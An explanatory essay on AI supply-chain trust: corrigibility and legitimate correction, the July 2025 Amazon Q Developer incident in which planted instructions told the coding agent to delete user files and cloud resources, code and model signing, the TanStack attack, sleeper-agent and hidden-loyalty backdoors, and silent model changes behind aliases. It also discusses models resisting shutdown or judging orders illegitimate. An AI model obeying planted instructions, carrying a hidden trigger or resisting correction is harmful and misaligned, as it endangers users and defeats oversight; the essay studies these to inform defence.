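"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) tries to design an agent that would accept a shutdown button, and finds this surprisingly hard. If the agent values its task more than being shut down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it values shutdown more, it has a reason to get the button pressed. The paper considers compensating the agent just enough to make the two outcomes equally good. Such an agent doesn't care whether anyone presses the button, so it also has no reason to keep the button working.

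Their definition depends on what the creators regard as a correction, so it assumes the creators are the ones making it. If a thief or a disloyal employee has taken over the update channel, a model that accepts every correction will obey that person instead.

The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave, addresses this case. Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has compromised its usual chain of authority, for instance by stealing its weights or training it without authorization. The same applies if Anthropic's own official processes involve extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive anyone, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic does not want a model to use its opinion of the people in charge to justify dangerous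 behavior.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that an insider with enough access to training could give a model a hidden loyalty to one person or a small group. The model would behave normally in tests but serve that person or group when it mattered, and if it helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on. The warning is about future systems, and the paper does not claim to have found such a model. A hidden loyalty would be harder for colleagues to catch than a changed system prompt, because they can read a prompt in a few minutes but cannot read a model's weights in the same way.

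Their work also contains the best argument for letting a model judge whether an order is legitimate. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and sometimes the attempt fails because enough of them refuse. AI systems that obey whoever controls them would remove that obstacle. A model is also present whenever someone tries to use it, including at 3:15 in the morning, and it can refuse even when the person giving the order has silenced the reviewers.

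A model can't easily judge who is entitled to change it, because it sees mostly text, and an unauthorized system prompt arrives in the same place as an authorized one. When SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, as Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* reported, legitimate control of Grok passed to a different company. A model that had learned to distrust strangers might well have mistaken the new owners for intruders. An attacker could exploit the same distrust by persuading a model that its real maker had been compromised. A model with bad goals, which most needs correcting, could call any correction illegitimate. Whoever can retrain the model can also retrain its judgment, so relying on it to refuse illegitimate changes offers little protection against the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe.

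Courts, auditors and regulators can demand records, question employees and establish who owns what, which a model cannot do from inside a conversation. But they act late and see only what they have the power to demand. After May 2025, the public had to rely on what xAI chose to publish, which did not include the instructions xAI blamed in July.

I think Anthropic is roughly right to distinguish refusing to act from resisting correction, because the risks are very different. If Grok had refused to put South Africa into an answer about baseball, and the instruction had somehow been legitimate, xAI would have lost very little and could still have retrained the model. If a model resists retraining because it has misjudged its owners, nobody may be able to correct the mistake. Refusal can still do harm, though. A model that distrusts sudden changes to its prompt might have ignored OpenAI's emergency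 instruction to stop flattering people, and a hospital that depends on a model will suffer if the model stops acting because of a false alarm.

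## Amazon Q Developer in July 2025: a tampered release, and what signing proves

On July 13, 2025, an outsider planted instructions in Amazon Q Developer, and Amazon delivered them to its customers four days later. xAI had disabled Grok's account five days before the instructions were planted, but Grok's problems had begun inside the company.

Amazon Q Developer is an assistant for programmers. Many people use it through an extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The assistant can run commands on the user's computer and, with the user's credentials, in their cloud account. The planted text was an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

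### What went out in version 1.84.0

Amazon publishes the extension's source code on GitHub, and an automated system builds each release from it. That system held a credential with more access than it should have had, according to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The outsider obtained the credential and used it to add malicious code to the source. The next release, version 1.84.0, included the code automatically.

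Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* works out the dates from public GitHub records. The code was added on Sunday, July 13, and the tampered version, 1.84.0, came out on July 17 at 20:29 UTC. Amazon's staff removed the code late on July 18 and released a clean version, 1.85.0, at 03:58 UTC on July 19. By this timeline, the tampered version was current for about 31 hours.

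Press reports gave a longer period. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, wrote that Amazon knew nothing until researchers contacted it on July 23, and that the clean version followed a day later. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* gives the same dates. The GitHub timestamps, which are better evidence, put the removal on July 18, as does Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant*. AWS's bulletin doesn't date the discovery, but the staff must have known something was wrong when they removed the code. Three people reviewed the removal, which Zenity Labs found was unusual for the project.

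The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* reports that AWS found the tampering while following up on a warning from a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences about a weakness in AWS's build service.

AWS told the public about the tampering on the evening of July 23, Pacific time, nearly five days after releasing the clean version and some hours after 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* broke the story. Until then, users of 1.84.0 had no particular reason to hurry to install 1.85.0. The Information, a technology news site, pointed out that an earlier notice would have let customers check their computers at once. It also quoted a former AWS manager's view that the silence was arguably a worse misstep than the malicious code.

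The extension had nearly one million installs, according to Toulas. That figure covers every version, so the number who received 1.84.0 in those 31 hours could be much smaller.

### Whether the code ran

AWS says that a syntax error prevented the malicious code from executing and that it therefore changed nothing in any customer's systems. But The Stack reported that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' machines, and Toulas mentions reports that the code ran but did no harm.

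Amazon's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), mostly reconciles the two accounts. The injected code ran whenever the extension started, but the syntax error made its call to the assistant fail. People could therefore see the code running even though the AI never received the instruction to delete anything. Amazon rated the severity 5.1 out of 10.

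SC Media reported that the hacker told 404 Media the defect was deliberate and the aim was to see whether Amazon would "publicly own up to their bad security". Whether or not that is true, Amazon's release process let the attacker's code through, and customers escaped harm because the code was defective.

Corey Quinn, who writes about AWS, doubted that the company could know that no customer had been harmed. The instructions would have recorded any deletions only on the affected computer, which AWS cannot inspect. Still, the code itself is fairly good evidence that no files were deleted, because every copy contained the same broken call. Quinn's objection would be decisive if the code had worked on some machines and failed on others. Even the reports that contradict AWS describe no lost files.

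AWS gives a weaker account of what else the attacker could have done. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, told The Stack that the same access covered other AWS programming tools. He asked when the attacker had obtained the credential, how much access it gave, and what AWS had asked GitHub to delete. AWS answers none of these questions in its bulletin.

### Copies already installed

AWS removed version 1.84.0 from its distribution channels, so nobody else could install it. In its bulletin, AWS acknowledged that the malicious code was still in the copies people already had, and told customers to stop using that version and update. Visual Studio Code updates extensions automatically unless the user turns this off, so the same automatic updates that delivered the tampered version probably also replaced most copies of it.

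AWS also asked for updates to "any forked or derivative copies", meaning versions that other people had built from Amazon's public code. AWS cannot push an update to those copies. When AWS repaired later flaws in the Amazon Q plugins, it again told the owners of derivative code to patch it themselves (*CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*).

The company was firmer in its bulletin than with reporters. The bulletin says that all installations of 1.84.0 should be removed from use, while a spokesperson told reporters that customers could install the new version "as an added precaution".

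### Hashes and signatures

AWS's bulletin also gives the hash of version 1.84.0, a string of 64 letters and digits. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256, the function AWS used. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives an entirely different one. Different files with the same hash must exist, but finding a pair would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make. A customer can therefore check whether a file is the tampered release by computing its hash and comparing it with the one in the bulletin.

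More often, a publisher posts the hash of a good file so that people can check their downloads. This catches damage in transit, but an intruder who can replace the file on a website can usually replace the hash beside it too. A digital signature addresses this problem in three steps.

1. The maker creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and distributes the public key in advance, for instance inside the product.
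2. For each release, the maker computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature.
3. The recipient computes the hash of the file that arrived, and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it.

RSA, a common signature scheme, does this with remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the file's hash is 4, the maker raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The recipient raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the hash, so the signature is good. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the recipient's calculation still gives 4, which doesn't match the new hash, so the check fails.

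Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key. Real keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which nobody has a practical way to factor.

None of this would have stopped version 1.84.0. Microsoft's marketplace signs the extensions it publishes, and Visual Studio Code checks the signature when it installs one. The attacker's code went into the source before Amazon built the release, so the file would have passed the check because it was exactly the one Amazon had submitted.

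Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that the attack might never have been possible if Amazon had protected its main code and required programmers to sign each change to it. The attacker had a credential for writing to the source, which is different from a programmer's private signing key. Under that requirement, the attacker's change would have failed the signature check before it reached a release, unless the stolen credential also gave the attacker a way to sign it.

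### The Update Framework

A simple signing system depends on one private key. If an attacker steals it, every user's software will accept whatever the attacker signs. Recovery is difficult because an instruction to distrust the old key would itself need a trusted signature.

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, started from the assumption that makers will lose keys. Two of them worked on the anonymity network Tor, whose users have powerful enemies. Their design, The Update Framework, limits what an attacker can do with any one key and gives the maker a way to replace it. The current specification divides the work among four roles:

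- the root role lists the keys for every role and the number of signatures each role needs;
- the targets role lists the files users may install, with the hash and size of each;
- the snapshot role records which versions of those lists belong together;
- the timestamp role states which snapshot is the latest.

The maker rarely needs the root keys, so it can keep them on devices that never connect to a network. The timestamp key has to stay online because the statement it signs expires quickly, perhaps within a day, and the maker must keep renewing it. An attacker who breaks into the update server may get the timestamp key but cannot use it to approve a new file.

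A user's device starts from a root list that came with the software. It looks for newer root lists and accepts one only if enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys have signed it. This lets the maker replace a stolen key without visiting every device. The device then fetches the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list, and checks the signatures, version number and expiry date of each. Finally, it downloads the file and checks its size and hash against the targets list.

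Requiring several signatures makes theft much harder. Suppose that each key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. If one key is enough to approve a release, the risk is 5 percent. If a release needs signatures from two of three keys, the attacker must steal at least two, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent.

Requiring two of three keys also lets the maker keep signing releases after losing one. Giving several people a key and accepting a signature from any one of them makes a forged release more likely. With seven keys, each with a 5 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that an attacker gets at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent. In practice thefts aren't fully independent, because people at one company tend to use the same laptops and fall for the same tricks.

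The expiry dates deal with an attacker who controls a user's connection but has no keys. Such an attacker can keep resending an old, properly signed message that no update is available, so the user never receives a repair. Once the timestamp has expired, the device can detect that it should have received a newer message.

In the Amazon case these protections would have helped only after the repair. The attacker had stolen no signing key, so Amazon's own process would have put the tampered file on the targets list and signed the list. Requiring two human signers would have given two people a chance to examine the release, but someone who sees only a hash can't judge whether the code is safe. After July 19, version 1.84.0 still had a valid signature. An attacker could have offered it again as the latest version, but devices following the framework would have refused it.

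### Refusing old versions and still going back

A device that rejects old versions protects its user from an attacker, but this also seems to rule out a rollback. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o without users' devices having to accept an older version. If a company's model ran on customers' phones, phones with this protection would reject the rollback.

The Update Framework avoids this conflict because devices compare the version numbers of the signed lists, not the age of the files they name. Suppose list 7 names a good model and list 8 names a bad one. To restore the good model, the maker signs list 9, which names it again, and devices accept the list because 9 is higher than 8. An attacker without the keys can't sign a new list and can only resend list 7, which devices reject because 7 is lower than 8.

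Ordinary software projects do much the same with product version numbers. Amazon removed the bad code and released the result as 1.85.0, although it could have told people to return to 1.83.0. When attackers tampered with TanStack, a collection of free website code libraries, in May 2026, the project also planned clean releases with higher numbers. *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), OSV's public copy of TanStack's security advisory, lists 1.169.5 as a bad version of one main package and 1.169.9 as the repaired one.

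Reissuing takes longer than rolling back, since the maker needs working keys and a build system it can trust, and may have neither at that point. An attacker who briefly holds the right keys can also sign a list with an enormous version number, which makes devices reject the maker's real updates as too old. The specification's remedy is to replace the stolen keys through the root role, after which devices discard the inflated number.

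### Public logs

A maker could still sign a special version and send it to one person. An insider might do this secretly, or a government might demand it. A transparency log makes such a version hard to hide. It is a public list of everything a maker has signed. Anyone can add to the list, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose false website certificates.

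The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one final hash is left. Changing any entry changes the final hash. To prove that the log contains a particular file, the operator supplies only the hashes needed to compute the final hash from that file's entry. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes. A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. An operator might show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare the final hashes they receive.

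If devices install only files that appear in the log, a maker that targets one user must either leave public evidence or have the device reject the file. But the log helps catch a malicious file only if somebody compares the entries with what the maker meant to release.

A log of releases would have listed 1.84.0 as official, because Amazon did release it. The log would have been more useful afterwards, for establishing the timeline. Zenity Labs could reconstruct the timeline partly because GH Archive, an independent service, keeps copies of public activity on GitHub, including a complaint by the hacker that is no longer on GitHub. Press reports and GitHub records also give dates for 1.85.0 that are five days apart, and a log would have shown the correct one.

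### Signing a model

An AI model usually comes as a folder, with the weights in several large files and the settings and the table that turns text into numbers in smaller ones. Tampering with a small file can also change the model's behavior, so signing only the weights isn't enough.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models in 2025. The maker's software hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature is a separate file distributed with the model, and a recipient can check the whole folder against it. Makers can sign with an ordinary private key, with a company certificate, or through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an existing online account and records it in a public log. Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, so the maker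 has no permanent key to lose.

Some makers adopted model signing early. NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalog in March 2025, and IBM signed its Granite 4.0 models that October. Google worked on a signing trial with Kaggle, a site it owns where people share models and data. Hugging Face, the largest hub for open models, lets people sign the changes they upload but doesn't require it. It also displays hashes for large files. For an unsigned model, a matching hash shows that the download is the file the hub holds, but not that the maker put it there. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people could use a publisher's signature to check that a hosted model was intact without relying on Hugging Face.

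The signature also stops applying once someone modifies the model. People often compress open models to run them on smaller computers, and each compressed copy has new hashes. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but the user must then trust that person as well as the original maker. Users of an API never receive the weights, so they have no file to check and need other methods to find out which model answered them.

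Model signing would have made no difference in the Amazon Q attack. The attacker planted instructions in the program around the model, not the model itself, and a signature on the weights does not cover that program. It would not cover Grok's system prompt either.

### Valid records on malicious packages

A provenance record is a signed statement of where, when and how someone built a file, so it gives more information than a plain signature. The TanStack attack is the best public test of such records so far, because the malicious packages had genuine ones.

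On May 11, 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two for each. Installing one ran a program that stole passwords and keys from the computer. The program also looked for other packages the victim maintained and tried to publish infected versions of them. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that the infection spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the French AI company Mistral. The maintainers of SLSA, the standard that defines these provenance records, wrote the analysis.

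The attacker ran code inside TanStack's official release process, and that code obtained temporary permission to publish. TanStack's *Postmortem* says that the attacker stole no publishing passwords from npm, the registry that distributes the packages. The records on the malicious packages correctly named the project and the release process, and SLSA describes these records as indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages.

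SLSA's maintainers dispute several reports that the records met the standard's Build Level 3. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the file and signs the record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't affect another or reach the keys that sign the record. The records npm produces by default reach Level 2, and the maintainers argue that a true Level 3 system would have blocked this attack. They have an obvious interest in defending their standard, but the attack did break the isolation rules they list. They also concede that Level 3 does not show whether the source code or the build's settings were written in good faith.

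Even Level 3 would not have prevented the Amazon attack. The attacker changed the source itself, so a perfectly isolated build system would have built the tampered release faithfully and recorded the build accurately. A newer part of the standard, the Source Track, records how each change entered the source and whether it had the required reviews. If Amazon had required this evidence before release, the attacker would have needed a reviewer's approval as well as the stolen credential. Of all these measures, the Source Track fits the Amazon case best, and it is similar to the second approver that might have stopped the May edit to Grok.

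SLSA also suggests having an independent party rebuild the package from the same source and compare the results. This would probably have exposed the malicious TanStack packages, because the malicious code came from a contaminated build and a clean build would have produced a different package. It would have been less reliable for Amazon, because a rebuild that repeated all of Amazon's steps would have reproduced the tampering.

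The most practical warning sign at TanStack was that both runs that published malicious packages had failed, which was visible without checking any signatures. The runs failed because the attacker's code broke the project's tests. A failed run should publish nothing, so an alert for any that did would have revealed the attack within minutes, according to SLSA. TanStack had no such alert. It considers the broken tests lucky, since a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

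Outside researchers reported the attack instead. TanStack and InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) both say this took about 20 minutes, but TanStack's timeline puts the public report at about 19:50, closer to half an hour after the first malicious package appeared.

Removing the packages took longer than finding them. To keep working software from disappearing, npm does not let a project withdraw a version if other packages depend on it. For nearly all of the affected packages, TanStack could only mark the bad versions as deprecated and ask npm's staff to remove them. TanStack says this restriction added hours during which people could still install them.

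The attacker also falsified the author's name on the malicious code, entering "claude" with an invented address, as though Anthropic's assistant had written it. Anyone can type any name into the author field, and some projects require signed changes partly so that people don't rely on that name.

### OpenAI replaces its certificates

Two OpenAI employees had installed infected TanStack packages. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached some of the company's internal code repositories and took a limited amount of credential material. Those repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. A signing certificate links a maker's name to its key, so someone who held OpenAI's could have signed a fake ChatGPT app that looked real. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so, or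 that the attackers had altered its software or reached users' data. It replaced the certificates as a precaution.

OpenAI had done the same for its Mac apps a month before. On March 31, 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used code library, and an automated step in OpenAI's signing process downloaded the malicious version. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not get the signing certificate. One cause was that the step used a movable version label, similar to a model alias, instead of naming one fixed version. OpenAI announced a new certificate on April 10 and said on May 13 that it would replace its certificates again.

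Both times, OpenAI delayed cancelling the old Mac certificate. Cancelling it makes macOS block new downloads and first launches of every app signed with it, including genuine ones. In April, OpenAI gave users until May 8 to update, and in May it gave them until June 12. In the meantime, it relied on notarization, a separate check in which Apple examines and approves an app. OpenAI arranged for Apple to stop approving new software signed with the old certificate. A fake app would then have had a valid OpenAI signature but no approval from Apple, and a Mac would have blocked it unless the user overrode the warning. This has the same advantage as requiring two signatures in The Update Framework, except that here Apple controls the second check.

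Cancelling a certificate can also serve as a partial recall. OpenAI warned that older versions of its Mac apps might stop working after the deadline. If a device checks signatures, the maker that controls the signing key can therefore pressure people who would otherwise never update.

After the Axios attack, OpenAI began rolling out in stages a setting that blocks packages published too recently. The setting would have kept the malware off the two employees' computers, but they hadn't received it yet. Researchers exposed the TanStack packages within about half an hour, so even a one-day delay would have been enough. Such a delay also holds up urgent fixes, and it would fail if everyone waited for someone else to find the problem. It would have worked here because security companies examine new packages rather than waiting to be attacked.

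### What a signed model can hide

Reviewers cannot read a model's weights the way they can read a prompt or a program, so a developer may unknowingly sign a model that learned a harmful behavior in training.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to have a hidden behavior of this kind. One model wrote safe code when the year in its instructions was 2023, and code with security holes when it was 2024. The behavior survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behavior sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the problem seem to be gone. The experiment doesn't show how often hidden behavior arises in practice, since the researchers put it there.

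Testing may never rule such behavior out. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a hidden behavior that no practical test will find if the tester can only put questions to the model. Access to the model's internal workings can help. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple detector could use the internal activity of one of the sleeper agents to predict with high accuracy when it was about to misbehave. But they had built those models for the experiment, and a hidden behavior that arose in another way might be harder to detect.

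Hashes are still useful to the people who do this testing. If a laboratory publishes a model's hash along with its test results, anyone with a copy can check whether it is the exact file the laboratory tested. If the laboratory later discovers a hidden behavior, users can identify the affected copies, just as AWS's customers could identify version 1.84.0.

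## The deepseek-chat model name: changes that users are not told about

People who use a model through an API know it only by its name. From May 2024, customers of the Chinese company DeepSeek could request deepseek-chat. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the model behind that name changed across ten releases over nineteen months. When DeepSeek released V2.5, it kept the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder so that customers' programs would keep working, and pointed both at the new model.

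The programs kept working, but a different model now wrote the answers under the same name. DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, so the updates weren't strictly silent. But a customer who didn't read the notes would have found out only if the answers changed enough to notice.

### Aliases and snapshots

The name deepseek-chat is an alias, so DeepSeek decides which model it stands for. OpenAI offers both an alias and a dated name for GPT-5. A program that requests gpt-5 gets whichever version OpenAI currently assigns to that name, while one that requests gpt-5-2025-08-07 gets the snapshot from that date. An alias suits customers who want fixes and improvements without doing any work, and who in effect leave open an update channel that only the provider can use.

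Users can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed version or one that can change. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used names without dates for fixed snapshots. Groq, which runs other companies' open models, automatically redirects requests for some older Llama names to newer versions.

Even a true snapshot keeps only the model constant, and its answers can still depend on the company hosting it. Microsoft's Azure by default puts a content filter in front of GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same model can behave differently on the two services. A host may also store the weights less precisely, which saves money and can change the answers. Together AI states that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq does not say how precisely it stores the same weights.

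### Testing the link between a safety report and a served model

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether an outsider can connect a published safety test to the model people use. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Google and the smaller Cohere and AI21, on 29 questions. The questions included whether a customer can pin an exact version and how many days' notice the company gives before retiring one. They scored seven hosts, which mostly run other companies' models, on a shorter list of four questions.

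One rater scored all nine companies, using public documents and ordinary API access, and saved more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies again, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. Where all nine scored zero, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result, which makes the zeros more trustworthy than the totals.

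The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8, although Meta restricted access to its API during part of the study and the rater could not inspect everything. Six of the seven hosts met three of their four criteria. The totals put a machine-readable changelog on the same scale as a safety report, so the answers to individual questions are more informative.

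| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes measured results from safety tests | 7 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

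Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but outsiders can't match the results to what customers receive. For example, the sycophancy score in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card is for a model called gpt-5-main. The card doesn't specify which dated snapshot that was, so a customer who calls gpt-5-2025-08-07 can't tell whether the score applies.

Anthropic came closest, stating in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that staff tested the final released snapshot, though some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest among several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Even here, outsiders have to trust the model name returned with each answer, because they cannot check the weights, system prompt or filters behind it. Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot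 the chatbot uses.

Replicate, one of the hosts, goes further: it identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can request the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that tying a test result to a served model is technically feasible, and that other companies just haven't done it. That seems right for honest companies, but a dishonest host could report one hash and run another file, since the customer can't see which file is running. Cryptographers have designed proofs that would remove the need for trust, but they are slow. Gao, Liang and Guestrin note in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) that a 2022 system took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

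### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague terms in existing rules, such as a "material" or "substantial" change, with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- If a change moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses, or adds a dangerous ability, the provider must repeat its full safety evaluation.
- If the answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift past a threshold, the provider must update its documentation.
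- If the provider changes a component around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing, it must log and disclose the change within a fixed time.

The component trigger covers the most cases so far. It would have applied to the 25-word limit in Claude Code and to every edit of Grok's prompt, without anyone having to measure the effect first. It would also produce very long logs, in which readers might easily miss an important edit.

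The other two triggers depend on thresholds, and the paper gives its numbers only as illustrations. A company could also keep its model's behavior stable on the known test prompts while it changed on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or keeping some private, but acknowledge that this would only reduce the problem.

They also ask for legal protection for people who test models in good faith. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either directly or through clauses about competing products that could be read as restricting it. Cohere, which came second in total transparency points, explicitly forbids benchmarking.

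### GPT-4 in 2023: better code that would not run

In the summer of 2023 many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm it in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 on several tasks. For the most quoted result, they took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for practicing programming, told the model to return only code, and submitted each answer unedited to the site's automatic judge. The share of answers that ran and passed fell from 52 percent for the March snapshot to 10 percent for the June one.

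AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that this measured a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. Despite the instruction to return only code, the June version had started to wrap its code in the punctuation that chat apps use to display a code block, which the judge could not run. In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and found that the share of correct answers had risen from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June.

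The critics found a more serious flaw in the test that asked whether a number was prime: all 500 numbers were prime. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither seemed to be working out the answer. Chen and colleagues then used 500 numbers of each kind, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0 percent for the March version to 51.1 percent for the June version.

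These results can be reconciled because the two tests used different composite numbers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84 percent on the mixed test. This method would have failed on the critics' test, which left out numbers with small factors. The March version's 84 percent is therefore weak evidence of mathematical skill, though this doesn't prove that the model relied on last digits.

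The objection is a good answer to the claim that GPT-4 had lost its abilities. It is less useful to someone whose program passed GPT-4's answers straight to another tool, because that program would have stopped working in June even though the code in those answers had improved. An average can also hide changes in individual answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed, with some becoming right and more becoming wrong.

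The June version was also safer, answering 31 percent of forbidden questions, down from 78 percent, when tested with a popular jailbreak, a text designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

The two versions in the study had different dates, and a customer who had pinned the March snapshot would have kept the March behavior until OpenAI withdrew it. The change surprised people who used the general name. Later writers sometimes wrongly describe the study as evidence of change under a fixed version. For example, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) write in *Test Before You Deploy* that the fall to 10 percent came without any version change. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker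 at all, and thought the lack of release notes might be more important.

### Changes that Anthropic did not notice

A release note can describe only changes that someone at the company knows about. In April 2024, after complaints that Claude 3 had gotten worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton said that could not have happened. He explained that the company loaded the model onto tens of thousands of identical servers from a file that never changed, and that it saw nowhere drift could occur (Willison, 2024).

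Sixteen months later Claude's answers did get worse, because of faults in the infrastructure that runs the model rather than in the model file. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each kind needs its own software adjustments. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025.

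The earliest issue described in Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) began on August 5 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8 percent of those requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one request sent to the wrong server.

On August 25, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips began to put odd characters or broken code in some answers. The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that translates the model's software into instructions for a chip. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word fragment from a list of the most likely candidates, and the compiler sometimes got that list wrong. The problem affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

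Anthropic opened a public incident in early September, about a month after the first fault began. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. According to Anthropic's own account, written by McAllister (2025), its evaluations had missed the problems, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different chips, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

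In *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find the bugs, and promised to run more sensitive evaluations in more places. Mike Hearn, commenting on the forum Hacker News, thought the company had overlooked a simpler measure, because it seemed to have no unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for individual pieces of code.

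The same pattern occurred again in spring 2026 with the three changes to Claude Code. This time Anthropic had made the changes on purpose but misjudged their effects. It began investigating complaints in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

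One user, Stella Laurenzo, worked out much of it herself by analyzing 6,852 Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from studying code before changing it to changing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but InfoQ (2026) judged that the symptoms matched closely. Laurenzo could do this analysis because she had the files, whereas someone with the same suspicion about a chatbot usually has only a few remembered conversations to compare.

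Anthropic has since promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. It has also run its automated code reviewer on the faulty memory change. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had enough of the surrounding code, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6.

### Detecting a change from the answers alone

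Comparing answers is difficult because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Chen and colleagues found that 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between its March and June versions, but 7 percent also changed when they ran the June version twice.

Gao and colleagues designed a test that allows for this randomness. It checks whether two batches of answers could have come from the same source.

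1. The tester chooses a set of prompts, say 25, and collects several answers to each from a trusted reference copy and from the service under test.
2. The tester measures how similar the answers are within each batch and between the two batches. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same character.
3. The distance between the sources is the average similarity within the reference batch, plus the average within the service's batch, minus twice the average between them.
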